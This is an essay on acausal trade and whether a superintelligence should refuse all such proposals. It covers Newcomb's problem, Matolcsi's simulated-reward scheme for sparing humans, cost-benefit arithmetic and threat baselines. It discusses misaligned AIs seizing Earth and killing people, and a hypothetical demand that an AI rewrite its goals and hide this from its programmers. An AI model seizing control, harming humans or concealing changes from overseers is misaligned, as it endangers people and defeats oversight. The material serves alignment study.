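# Should a superintelligence refuse every acausal proposal?

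## What is an acausal proposal, and what does refusing all of them mean?

An acausal proposal is an offer or threat that an agent infers by reasoning about another party with whom it has no causal contact. The other party may be too far away for any signal to arrive, or it may be running the agent's world as a simulation without revealing itself. The agent works out that such a party could exist, what it would want, and what it would do in return, then has to decide whether this should change its own behavior.

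The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It comes up mostly in writing about superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than people, because such a system could model distant minds in much more detail than a person can. One simple response is blanket refusal, the policy of never letting an unverifiable acausal proposal, benign or hostile, change what one does. A policy here is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face. An older puzzle about two boxes helps show what this rule would give up and what it might prevent.

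### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor with a good record of forecasting choices sets two boxes in front of an agent. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and the agent may take either the closed box alone or both. The predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. It made its forecast and left before the agent chooses.

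Causal decision theory holds that an agent should choose based on what its act will cause. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the closed box. If the chance that the closed box holds the million is q, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the causal agent takes both and usually finds the closed box empty.

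Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if it were setting its decision procedure's output wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, including in the predictor's forecast. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At p = 0.99, these are $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever p exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

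A logical agent does not always take just one box. If the predictor puts the million in for everybody, the forecast doesn't affect the payment, so the agent takes both boxes. The agent's choice depends on responsiveness, which is how much more likely the other party is to pay if the agent accepts than if it refuses. In Newcomb's problem, responsiveness is 2p − 1, where p is the predictor's accuracy, and giving up the $1,000 is worthwhile once responsiveness exceeds one in a thousand.

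### From prediction to trade

In acausal trade, each side predicts what the other will do. Suppose two agents are in regions of the universe that cannot exchange signals, and each cares about what happens in both regions. Each can give up one unit of what it values to produce three units of what the other values. A causal agent keeps its unit, because giving it up cannot cause the other agent to give anything back. Two logical agents can both finish two units ahead if each gives exactly when it predicts that the other will give.

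Neither agent can rely on reputation, retaliation or a court. An agent gains nothing by planning to back out at the last moment if the other predicts well, because the other will predict that too. Each must also conclude that a suitable partner probably exists and guess what that partner wants, without receiving any message from it.

### The sparing offer

David Matolcsi (2024) describes one such proposal in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He asks what could give a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of its makers, a reason to leave humans alive after it has seized control of the Earth.

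The offer comes from a civilisation in a different world. That civilisation builds a superintelligence that shares its values, spreads over a large part of the universe, and uses a small fraction of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build general AI. When a misaligned AI takes over inside one of these simulations, the civilisation watches what it does. The AI must prevent any other dangerous AI from arising and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. Rewriting its code is a commitment, a step that binds the AI's later choices even if it would then prefer otherwise. The AI has to do this before it becomes smart or well informed enough to judge whether it lives in a simulation.

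If the AI does all this, and the civilisation's own superintelligences confirm that the commitment also holds for the AI's successors, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. It may use them for anything except torturing sentient beings. Matolcsi would reduce this reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while gaining power. If the AI harms the humans, or puts effort into testing whether its world is real before making the commitment, the simulators stop it, and the best it can then expect is a server to run on.

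Suppose an AI has seized the real Earth. Nobody is watching or will reward it, but it cannot verify this. If successful civilisations run many of these simulations, most AIs in its position are inside one. Matolcsi's clearest example is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. By complying, it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. It can still conquer everything beyond the Earth. As it does so, it will grow more confident that its world is real, since few simulators would bother to simulate so large a world, but by then it will already have committed to complying.

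The scheme works only if a young AI cannot tell that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi argues that the simulators could fool it because they would be far more capable. The AI under test is just clever enough to take over a planet and has had no time to build greater minds, while the simulators control a good part of a universe. They could interfere with its sensors, or even with its thinking. If computer simulations proved unconvincing, they could let life evolve on physical planets under a fake sky. The AI also cannot know what forms of computation exist outside its world, where the laws of physics may differ. Matolcsi concedes to Nate Soares, the AI safety researcher whose earlier post he was answering, that people with present technology could not fool the AI.

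Despite his title, Matolcsi says the proposal contains no trick. People in the worlds that succeed give up real planets to save people in the worlds that fail, and he regards this as basically acausal trade. The simulations do affect which agents would accept. In the comments he agreed that, for a maximiser with a logical decision theory, a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth no more than one with a reward of ten million. A causal agent would give nothing to a partner it can never affect, but if it suspects it is in a simulation, it has an ordinary causal reason to please whoever is running the simulation. Matolcsi wants many simulations partly with such AIs in mind.

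The AI cannot check that any civilisation succeeded, that it runs the simulations, or that it gives the promised reward. Matolcsi hopes that a future AI will read his essay and treat it as evidence that civilisations like ours run such simulations and give the reward. One commenter replied that nothing people do today would bind them once their circumstances had changed so much.

Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an early forum about superhuman AI. Nelson called the scheme "AI Deterrence" and kept a list on his blog of ways it could fail, which he revised in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). He also noticed that the philosopher Adam Elga had examined a human version in 2004. In Elga's story, a villain named Dr. Evil learns that he may be a duplicate whom his enemies will torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational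 Dr. Evil would surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with that answer. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) touches on the idea under the name "anthropic capture", and Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* has a section on "Rolf Nelson's attack".

### A threat built the same way

A simulator with worse intentions could use the same method. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a distant superintelligence that simulates so many copies of a young AI that the AI cannot tell whether it is one of them. Running the copies would take few resources, and the superintelligence could gain control over everything the young AI might later own. It would benefit even more if it could make the AI expect the simulations without running any.

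A companion page, Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, describes a threat. An AI imagines what a paperclip maximiser would do if it were running the simulation. It concludes that the maximiser will do something very bad unless the AI rewrites its own goals, starts filling the universe with paperclips, and hides the change from its programmers. To the AI, this looks much like the sparing offer, because both involve an unseen simulator, a demand, and a consequence it cannot check. Here too, the distant party never touches the AI. The immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of that party, so an AI that never built the model would not face the threat.

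### Threats, all proposals, or the thought itself

An AI could respond to this danger by refusing only threats. Matolcsi designed his offer to be acceptable under such a rule. Even an AI that refuses to cooperate gets its server, so being created never leaves it worse off. He wants this partly for moral reasons and partly so that the offer will not count as a threat. Whether it does depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. If the offer is not a threat, an AI that refuses only threats can still accept the ten planets.

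An AI that refuses every acausal proposal would also refuse the offer of planets. The earliest statement of this policy appears to be in Nelson's original list of obstacles to his scheme, from December 2007. He imagined an AI with an explicit goal of not letting itself be manipulated, "neither through rewards nor punishments", even when giving way would help it achieve its other goals. He did not recommend this policy. He called some of the other obstacles irrational, such as an AI that wrongly dismisses the possibility of being in a simulation, because such AIs would on average do worse by their own goals. He did not say the same of the AI that refuses manipulation. His 2012 list includes a narrower version, an AI that regards deterrence as "coercion" and has a policy of ignoring it or retaliating.

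Arbital suggests a more drastic remedy, designing the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". The argument is that no known task requires a limited AI to think about distant superintelligences. But designers would have to stop a capable system from thinking about a subject it would naturally take up, for instance when it wondered why humans have never seen signs of alien life. A commenter on the Arbital page about simulated copies thought it "pretty futile" to try this with sophisticated systems.

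An AI that follows blanket refusal may still model distant minds as closely as it likes, and may even conclude that it probably lives in a simulation. It then does what it would have done if no proposal had occurred to it. The rule covers only proposals that the agent cannot verify, so the agent can still trade with parties it meets, or take one box from a predictor whose record it has seen. The rule does not follow from causal decision theory, since a causal agent that suspects it is in a simulation may well accept an offer of payment for sparing humanity. An AI with its own reasons to spare humanity would still do so under blanket refusal, but it would not count the hoped-for payment among those reasons.

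### The argument for refusing everything

The case for blanket refusal has three premises.

1. A superintelligence loses little by ignoring every unverifiable acausal proposal.
2. Screening, which means examining proposals in order to accept the good ones and refuse the rest, is costly, and hostile parties can exploit it.
3. If distant parties can predict that an agent will refuse everything, they have no incentive to threaten it.

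These claims imply that a superintelligence would be wise to refuse every acausal proposal. No single author seems to have made the whole argument. The combination of claims and the conclusion are reconstructed here from the work of people who were mostly arguing about something else.

Doubts about whether humans could compensate the AI support the claim that little is lost. In remarks that Matolcsi quotes, Soares suggested that the surviving civilisations may be very rare, that they would have many different kinds of AI to compensate, and that they might prefer to spend their resources in other ways. Nelson added that the compensation might not make up for what the AI would lose by changing its plans at all. Both men were asking whether humanity can count on such a rescue, and the reconstruction turns their doubts into advice for the AI.

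Arbital raises the worry about screening, which is that an AI has to model a hostile mind to judge its proposals, and modeling it exposes the AI to danger. Arbital's warning concerns AIs whose makers cannot yet be confident of their values or robustness, and extending it to a mature superintelligence is again a reconstruction. On incentives, Matolcsi reports Soares's view that a smart AI would refuse to give in to threats, so threatening it would not work. This point covers only threats, and extending it to friendly offers requires the premise about screening, because an agent that cannot reliably tell threats from offers must refuse both to be sure of refusing every threat.

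The counterargument is that once agents can model each other's policies, an agent could refuse threats and accept good offers. Others would have just as little incentive to threaten it as if it refused everything, and it would also benefit from the offers. Blanket refusal would then be dominated, meaning that another policy does at least as well in every case considered and better in some.

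## How much would an AI lose by ignoring every proposal?

The case for refusing every acausal proposal starts from the premise that an AI loses little by doing so. Part of that premise is arithmetic, and the rest depends on how likely it is that anyone making a proposal would deliver what they offered.

### The break-even point

Suppose that accepting a proposal costs an AI an amount C, and that a distant party may make a payment worth B to it. The payment arrives with probability a if the AI accepts, and with probability n if it refuses. Accepting is then worth a × B − C and refusing is worth n × B, so accepting is better when

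(a − n) × B > C.

The difference a − n is the responsiveness. Accepting is worthwhile when responsiveness times the payment B exceeds the cost C, so the break-even responsiveness is C/B. In Newcomb's problem, this threshold is one in a thousand.

In the sparing offer, the AI gives up one planet and the civilisation gives it ten in return, so the break-even responsiveness is 10%. At a responsiveness of 1%, an AI that accepts expects to lose 0.9 planets (0.01 × 10 − 1). At 50%, it expects to gain four. The threshold is slightly lower for a causal AI that thinks it may be in a simulation, because it gives up the planet only if its world is real. If s is the probability it assigns to being in a simulation where it would be rewarded, it expects to gain 10s − (1 − s) planets, which is positive when s is above 1/11, or about 9%.

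Ten percent is fairly demanding, because a civilisation has to succeed, decide to run the scheme, judge the AI's conduct correctly and then hand over the planets. If each step has an even chance given the ones before it, responsiveness is one in sixteen, or about 6%, and the AI should refuse. But if the civilisation offers twenty planets instead of ten, the break-even point falls to 5% and the AI should accept. Matolcsi calls ten a made-up number and expects the payers to raise it until the AI gains by a wide margin. A sceptic therefore has to show either that responsiveness is very low or that the payers would run out of resources before they could offer enough.

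### What a planet is worth

Soares estimates that a star system holds roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so by mass a planet like ours is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ of the total. The gain of four planets at 50% responsiveness is then about 10⁻²⁹ of the reachable universe, and the loss at 1% is about a quarter of that. These numbers are very rough. If each galaxy holds a hundred billion stars, the galaxy counts that Matolcsi takes from the philosopher Toby Ord imply a share per star several hundred times larger than Soares's.

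Low stakes alone don't justify ignoring such offers, because if a planet is trivial to the AI, so is whatever it would give up by accepting. An AI that values resources linearly, so that twice as many planets are exactly twice as good, has no threshold below which gains stop mattering. Whether it should accept depends only on whether the expected value is positive, which in turn depends on responsiveness.

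The small size of the gain could still matter if thinking about proposals delays the AI's expansion. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of what is reachable. If that loss is spread evenly over the year, a delay of about two trillionths of a second would cancel the expected gain of four planets. On the larger estimate of a star's share, it would take about a billionth of a second. An AI that held up its first probes to consider the offer would lose far more than ten planets. Neither Ord nor Matolcsi makes this comparison, but it seems to me the best support for the premise that an AI loses little by refusing.

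This argument is weaker than it looks, though. The AI can think while it builds, and Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to spend a long time on such questions anyway before it launches probes it may be unable to control. The comparison also assumes that the payment stays at ten planets, but it could change.

### An AI that wants only so much

The answer changes for an AI with bounded goals, such as one that wants only to survive or to finish a large but limited task. An extra planet is worth almost nothing to such an AI, so it would give up very little by sparing the Earth, but it would lose everything if it were switched off.

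Matolcsi proposes different terms for such an AI. In a simulation, the simulators guarantee its survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human values and will protect it. Its chance of survival there is 50% if it only leaves the humans safe and free, and at most 25% if it harms them needlessly. For an AI that thinks its world is equally likely to be real or simulated, and that would certainly survive in the real world if it kept power, the overall chance of survival is at most 62.5% if it ignores the offer and harms the humans, and 75% if it spares them. If it hands over power, and the promised protection fails 1% of the time in the real world, its chance is 99.5%.

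Even if this AI puts the chance of a simulation at only 1%, sparing the humans gives it 99.5%, against 99.25% for ignoring the offer. An agent of this kind can lose a lot by refusing every proposal. Matolcsi thinks it could avoid this loss by conquering the universe, simulating its own early life many times and granting success to every copy, so that most of its copies would be in simulations that let them succeed. He says he does not know how to weigh that strategy.

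### Does anyone's conduct depend on the AI's?

Soares's main requirement is that the other party's conduct must depend on what the AI does. He applies it to humans who hold an AI captive and release it in the hope that it will leave them a star system. The AI gains a universe and gives up 10⁻²⁴ of it, so the trade would seem worthwhile if the AI's willingness to keep its side raised the chance of release by just over 10⁻²⁴. Soares thinks a superintelligence could establish that the true figure was lower. He estimates that this takes only about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence. The AI could study how the humans reached their decision and see that they never looked at the part of its mind that determined whether it would leave them the star system. If they would have released a treacherous AI anyway, it has no reason to give them anything.

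Those making the sparing offer are in a much better position because they have superintelligences that can inspect the AI under test and watch what it does. Whether they reward the AI can therefore depend closely on its behavior. Matolcsi concludes that Soares's argument does not apply to his proposal, and he appears to be right about this.

Soares's other objection is that successful civilisations may be very rare. He explains it using Everett branches, the parallel histories that exist if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. A person who gives humanity a 20% chance of success is expressing ignorance, which does not mean that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches. The outcome may already be settled in nearly all of them. If success required 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, the surviving branches would make up about one part in 2⁷⁵ of the total, and could hardly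 provide one star for the failed branches even by giving up everything they owned. Survivors from branches that split off earlier would be more numerous, but they would also have many more failed worlds to rescue.

Matolcsi answers that the payers need only resemble us, so the relevant odds are those of a civilisation like ours starting perhaps two hundred years ago. In the comments on his essay, he and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also argued from Soares's own career. If Soares's work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one part in ten billion, they argued, then a handful of quantum events must shift the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵, because such an event could have changed whether he was born. Soares replied that he had meant the figure for the extreme case of people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching. He agreed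 that 75 coincidences starting fifty years ago would very likely be enough to save us.

That exchange removes the most extreme version of the objection, but the survivors would still have limited resources to trade. Greenblatt remarked that if only one branch in ten billion survives, the position is still "rough from a trade perspective". Survivors at those odds could offer an AI many times what the Earth is worth, but not enough to compensate it for one year of delay at Ord's rate.

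### Demands that cancel

Even if simulators exist, Soares sees no particular reason why they should reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well or for making corkscrews. This resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, that a god who rewards unbelief is as easy to imagine as one who rewards faith.

Demands that cancel each other out reduce responsiveness, because they raise the chance that the AI is rewarded for refusing. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 15% chance that its simulators will reward it for sparing humans, and a 12% chance that they will give it the same reward for refusing. Responsiveness is then only 3%, so an offer of ten planets for one is a bad trade. If the two chances were equal, no reward would be large enough to justify accepting.

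Matolcsi replies that a young AI would consider who might want to simulate the Earth at just this moment. The obvious candidates are the descendants of a civilisation like ours. Some would be misaligned AIs, but he thinks a civilisation that kept its human values has at least as good a reason to run the simulation. He says one way his hope could fail is if there are too many simulators with too many goals, but he thinks this is quite unlikely.

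His reply makes exact cancellation implausible, but it does less to show that the remaining difference is large. Under his original terms, an AI needs a gap of ten percentage points, and humans being the most salient simulators does not establish one. Larger payments would reduce the gap required, so the important question is again what resources the payers have.

### Humanity's odds as a ceiling

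Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter on the essay, argued that a victorious AI could also run simulations, in which the young AI faces no penalty for doing as it likes. Suppose humanity had a chance p of winning and would run s simulations of young AIs if it did. To hold its younger self's credence that it is in a human-run simulation down to p′, the AI would need only about s × p/p′ simulations of its own. With p at 1% and a million human simulations, about 100,000 would leave the young AI roughly 90% confident that it was free to act. The AI's simulations could also be short and crude, and as the likely winner it has more resources for running them.

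Bushnaq doubted that such a race would happen, because a maximiser with a good decision theory would choose whichever conduct goes with the most paperclips overall, however many copies of itself anyone ran. Its choice would depend on humanity's chance of winning and how much humanity would give it after winning. He compared this to two people disputing a pie. If one of them would win a fight with probability 1 − p, a settlement may leave the other a share proportional to p. Humanity gets whatever that share provides, and he saw no reason why that should be a billion years of life on Earth rather than one.

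Greenblatt accepted the ceiling but argued that it is high enough, because he thought one part in a hundred million of expected resources should suffice to keep humans from being killed. He guessed that evolved life ends up controlling about half of all resources, and thought there would probably still be enough to secure human survival if the true share were one in a thousand. Matolcsi added that running simulations would take fewer resources than the rest of Bushnaq's race. The AI would also have to offer more than humanity for the young AIs' cooperation. Some humans would willingly give up ten planets to save one, which a linear maximiser would never do.

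Bushnaq's argument therefore limits how much humanity can get by trading with the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI gains nothing from the trade. It does undermine the idea that the number of simulations alone could push a well-designed AI into a bad trade.

### The claim that acausal trade is impossible

An AI would lose nothing by refusing acausal trade if such trade could never work. Heinen (2022) argues that it couldn't in *Universes Out of Sync*, a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal. Heinen is criticizing a speculative essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which AIs in separate universes simulate one another perfectly and negotiate with the simulations.

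Heinen argues that both perfect and imperfect simulations pose problems for acausal trade. A perfect simulation of a universe would be qualitatively identical to a real universe, and so would be one. Alexander assumes that real universes cannot communicate, so an AI could not observe its own perfect simulation, and trade would fail. An imperfect simulation would drift away from the universe it copies, and the AI could not tell. To limit the drift, every AI would have to stay simple enough for the others to simulate, but they could arrange this only if they were already trading acausally.

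The first half of the dilemma confuses an AI's relation to a program running on its own hardware with the relation between Alexander's universes. The universes cannot communicate because they are causally separate, but the AI and the program are not causally separate, however faithful the program is. The second half is a problem for Alexander's version, which needs perfect prediction, but it has little force against the test above, which requires only a responsiveness greater than C/B. An agent can predict one decision somewhat better than chance without keeping a whole universe in step.

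### Delay, and what payers could afford

So far we have counted the AI's loss from sparing humanity as one planet. The true loss may be much larger, because an AI that turned the whole Earth into a factory could launch its probes sooner. At Ord's rate, a year's delay would lose the AI the equivalent of about 10²⁰ planets on Soares's scale, so a reward of ten planets would be too small to make up for it.

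Matolcsi accepts this and raises the offer. He also allows for rival civilisations that may be expanding towards us. The nearest are probably at least a hundred million light years away, so he estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of reachable resources. He thinks enough people would contribute for an offer of one part in ten million. That is ten times the loss, so the break-even responsiveness is still 10%, but the amounts at stake are far larger. At 50% responsiveness the AI gains four parts in a hundred million, as much as it would lose in four years of delay. An AI that refused because thinking wastes time would then be making a serious mistake.

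The loss could also be smaller. In September 2025, Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimated that the AI would lose well under one billionth of the resources it would eventually control. If it kept people only as digital copies, the loss might be closer to one trillionth.

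Whether successful civilisations can offer enough depends on how many failed ones there are for each success. If a fraction q of civilisations succeed and each sets aside a share b of its resources, each AI in a failed world can expect b × q/(1 − q). If b is one part in ten million and the deal requires an AI to give up one part in a hundred million, at least one civilisation in eleven must succeed. If the AI gives up only one billionth, Greenblatt's upper figure, one in a hundred is enough. The deal may therefore work at odds of success that many people would consider pessimistic, but it fails at the odds Soares has in mind unless the successful civilisations give up far more than a ten-millionth of their resources.

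Future people may not want to give up even a hundred-millionth of their wealth. One of Matolcsi's commenters argued that people today would barely miss that much because extra money does less and less for them, but that future people who valued each extra unit of resources equally would feel the whole loss. Soares has a similar doubt, and Matolcsi answers that the payments require only a small minority who still care about the dead.

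### Cooperation on a larger scale

An AI that refuses every acausal proposal gives up more than rewards for sparing humans. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues for a much wider kind of trade. He starts from a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people each choose, without communicating, either to give every other player $2 or to take $5 for themselves. Each player does better by taking the $5 whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if they all give and only $5 if they all take. When the players know that they think alike, each has reason to give, because giving is evidence that the others will give too.

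Oesterheld applies this to agents scattered across a very large universe or many universes. In his simplest model, each agent can produce a benefit u for its own values or a benefit v for each of k randomly chosen others. If all the agents decide alike, each gets k × v on average if they help and u if they don't, so helping is better whenever k × v exceeds u. This can happen because many values have diminishing returns. An agent that has already removed nearly all the suffering in its own region might be able to do only a little more there, but a hundred times as much for an agent that cares about art.

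He does not think the agents need to be near copies. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, it can expect ten million more cooperators. He also does not regard this as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast reward dominates a decision. Many small, largely independent chances add up to a nearly certain result, just as a large box of balls will almost surely contain some blue ones if each has a one in a thousand chance of being blue.

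Having many cooperators does little for a single agent if their help is spread over many recipients. If those ten million extra cooperators spread their help over a billion recipients, the agent expects only a hundredth of v from them for each recipient a cooperator helps, the same as in the original test at 1% responsiveness. The result changes if many agents share the AI's goals and it cares about the total they achieve. Its choice then shifts both what those agents give up and what others give them by the same small percentage. The weakness of the correlation largely cancels out, and the comparison is again roughly between k × v and u, so a responsiveness of 1% might be no reason for such an AI to refuse.

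The remaining question is whether anyone can make paperclips with fewer resources than a paperclip maximiser can. Soares thinks not, because filling a universe with paperclips takes the fewest resources where such an AI is already at work. Gains are possible only where other agents have more resources than they can put to good use. That may be true of agents with some human values, but nobody in this debate has a credible estimate of how much of the universe it applies to.

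In a series of posts on acausal trade, Stuart Armstrong concluded that most of the obstacles are practical, although he had expected deep theoretical ones. Agents may be so unlike one another that none can guess which others exist. Their goals or ideas of fairness may be incompatible, and many designers may deliberately build agents that do not trade. He also describes a "double decrease", in which each member of a smaller trading network gains less and so contributes less. If each member's contribution is proportional to the number of members, halving the membership cuts the total to a quarter. But the number of potential partners could be absurdly large, and Armstrong thinks trade may happen anyway.

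Because of the double decrease, how much a superintelligence loses by refusing depends on what the others do. If most of them also refuse, it loses almost nothing, but if many are actively cooperating, it loses a great deal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* still treats such a large, active network as worth pursuing. It lists encouraging this kind of cooperation among the ways to fund things that many people value but would rather have others pay for.

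### Who bears the loss

A linear maximiser that refuses an offer of ten planets loses at most a few planets in expectation, but the humans on the planet in question may lose their lives. Any estimate of the AI's loss excludes their deaths because the AI is assumed to be indifferent to them.

Greenblatt's estimates give some idea of how much humans would lose. If misaligned AIs take over, Redwood Research expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. The figures aren't higher largely because keeping people alive would take so few resources. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs will have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about 70% likely that this motivation will exist and be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Acausal trade is only one possible source of this motivation. Others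 include the AI's own preferences and ordinary trade with aliens it may meet, and he doesn't estimate the sources separately. He considers it plausible that nearly all distant parties would rather use their resources for something else, but notes that a tiny fraction of them could be enough.

One reader of his notes was more doubtful and thought trade with other Everett branches had about a 1% chance of making the AI care. If an AI takeover would otherwise kill everyone, that 1% chance would save about eighty million lives in expectation. An AI that refused every proposal would remove that chance.

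An AI that ignored every acausal proposal would still have some outside reason to preserve people. Soares expects that an AI might store copies of human minds to sell to aliens at the borders of its territory. A blanket refusal would allow these sales because the AI and the aliens can meet. Soares does not find this comforting, since some buyers would have their own purposes for us.

The trade also requires one side to give up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi admits that a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing across all worlds, would reject his scheme for this reason. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

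## Why is it hard to tell a good offer from a threat or a trick?

An AI that could pick out the good proposals would have no reason to refuse them all. It would accept an offer of ten planets from simulators who would deliver them, and ignore a paperclip maximiser that demands its obedience. The case for blanket refusal therefore depends on its second premise, that screening takes too much effort or goes wrong too often. Screening is hard partly because people disagree about what makes a proposal a threat, and partly because a dishonest party can copy much of what an honest one would do.

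### What makes a proposal a threat

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), Vladimir Nesov compares proposals with a default, which is what would happen if the other party made no strategic move. Blackmail leaves the target with two options, both worse than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer. In ordinary trade, the proposal is better for the target than the default. Nesov uses "blackmail" loosely. The *Blackmail / Extortion* page on LessWrong, the forum where he was writing, treats extortion as the wider term for threatening people to make them hand something over.

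One of his commenters supplied a good test case. A child is drowning in a pond, and a swimmer tells the child's father that he will attempt a rescue only for $1,000. Suppose the father values the child's life at 100 and the fee at 1. (These figures are invented.)

| What the father does | Value to him | Compared with a swimmer who would have helped anyway | Compared with a swimmer who would have walked on |
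|---|---|---|---|
| Pays, and the child lives | 99 | −1 | +99 |
| Refuses, and the child drowns | 0 | −100 | 0 |

If the swimmer would have helped anyway, the father faces a threat, because paying and refusing both leave him worse off than he would have been without the proposal. If the swimmer would have walked on, the father has received an offer, because paying leaves him much better off and refusing leaves him where he was. Paying and refusing lead to the same outcomes in both cases.

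Nesov doubted that a decision-maker could use this distinction. Once the swimmer has named his price, the father knows that the swimmer did not simply jump in, so the father has to classify the demand by comparing it with an event he knows did not happen. Without a principled way to choose that event, not bombing someone's car would count as a gift. Nesov suspected that people call a proposal blackmail when they intuitively feel they should not cooperate. If so, people who follow the rule "never give in to blackmail" rely mostly on whatever produces that intuition to decide which proposals to refuse.

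Another commenter suggested telling offers from threats by asking what the other party would have done if it had thought the target did not respond to incentives. A kind swimmer would have saved the child anyway, so his demand is a threat, but the same demand from a paperclip maximiser is an offer, because it would have let the child drown. Nesov replied that an agent that responds to no incentives is not well defined, because one still has to say what it does instead. The commenter had already noticed that an agent could rewrite its own preferences so that it enjoyed hurting people. Its demands would then pass as offers, since it would have done the harm anyway. The target could answer that the agent would never have rewritten itself without expecting someone to give in, but the target would then have to reconstruct that earlier decision, which raises the same problem.

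Philosophers have disagreed about the baseline for much longer. Most work on coercion since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay has used a baseline, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. Nozick's was the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected without threatening them. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the proposer's contribution. Even the kind swimmer makes an offer by that standard, because the child would drown without him.

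A moral baseline can give a different answer from one based on expectations. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and proposes to stop if the slave does something for him. The proposal is better than what the slave expects but far worse than what the owner owes him. An AI would struggle to apply either standard to a distant party, because it has no past dealings from which to form expectations, and a party such as a paperclip maximiser may share none of its ideas about what agents owe each other.

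In everyday life, a useful clue is how much it would cost the person making a demand to follow through if refused. *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, a discussion on the same forum, gives the example of a contract to build a car for £100 that does not mention the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, and the buyer much prefers black. Suppose the maker asks for another £50 to use the black paint. The contract allows green, but using it would cost him £149 more, and he would have no reason to consider it except to put pressure on the buyer.

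Nesov wondered whether the default could be whatever uses the fewest resources, though he said he couldn't see how to make this precise. A commenter pointed out that a man who enjoys blowing up cars may demand $10,000 to leave one alone. He is making a threat even though he would rather set off the bomb. Resource use is therefore a poor clue when the other party's tastes are unknown, and an AI can only guess at the tastes of a distant mind.

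A different commenter proposed dropping the baseline and asking what one wants other people to do. Paying blackmailers encourages people to dig up secrets, while buying from traders encourages them to stock useful goods. People therefore want to attract traders but not blackmailers. An AI would ask whether it would be better off if parties like the one making the proposal took no interest in it. This test is probably closer to the purpose of a rule against threats than a baseline is, but the AI still has to forecast how parties it cannot observe would respond to its policy.

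### Is the sparing offer a threat?

Matolcsi compares being simulated with never having existed, so by his baseline even an AI that refuses and gets only its server is better off. Frankfurt's method seems to support him, because the simulated AI would not exist without the simulators.

Soares replied in the comments that the answer depends on what the AI cares about. A paperclip maximiser loses nothing when simulated copies of it get nothing, because it cares only about the number of paperclips. An AI does lose if it cares about its own experiences and gives them more weight the more copies of it have them, because if humans ran no simulations, nearly all of its experience would be of having won. Soares said that for such an AI the scheme is "a threat, in the technical sense". The humans would have no reason to make the proposal if the AI always refused, and the AI would be better off if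 they had never made it.

The first condition does not separate threats from offers, because a shopkeeper also has no reason to approach someone who never buys. The second does, but whether it holds depends on how the AI combines the experiences of its copies.

Matolcsi's terms for an AI that wants only to survive can be read as an offer or a threat. Suppose there is one simulated copy for each real AI, and the real one would certainly survive if nobody ran the scheme. With the scheme, the AI's average chance of survival is at most the 99.5% worked out earlier, which it gets by handing over power. An AI that averages over its copies therefore faces a threat, because the scheme lowers its chance of survival whatever it chooses.

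An AI that adds up its surviving copies gets the opposite result. Without the scheme, it expects one survivor. With the scheme, it expects up to 1.25 survivors if it harms the humans, 1.5 if it spares them, and 1.99 if it hands over power. All three are improvements, so for this AI the scheme is an offer. Neither Soares nor Matolcsi did this calculation, but it suggests that they could agree on every fact about the simulations and still classify the proposal differently.

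Matolcsi answered that he was trying to deal with paperclip maximisers and had never threatened to destroy any paperclips. Greenblatt accepted that simulating an AI that counts its own experiences could be a threat, which he called "unfortunate". He thought a deal might still be possible with AIs that were happy to be simulated in return for, say, a millionth of the universe.

The proposal is an offer to an AI that cares only about the outside world, because refusing leaves it with what it would have had anyway. If an AI cares about its own experience or survival, whether the proposal is an offer may depend on the AI's values, and the simulators' good intentions cannot settle the question independently of those values.

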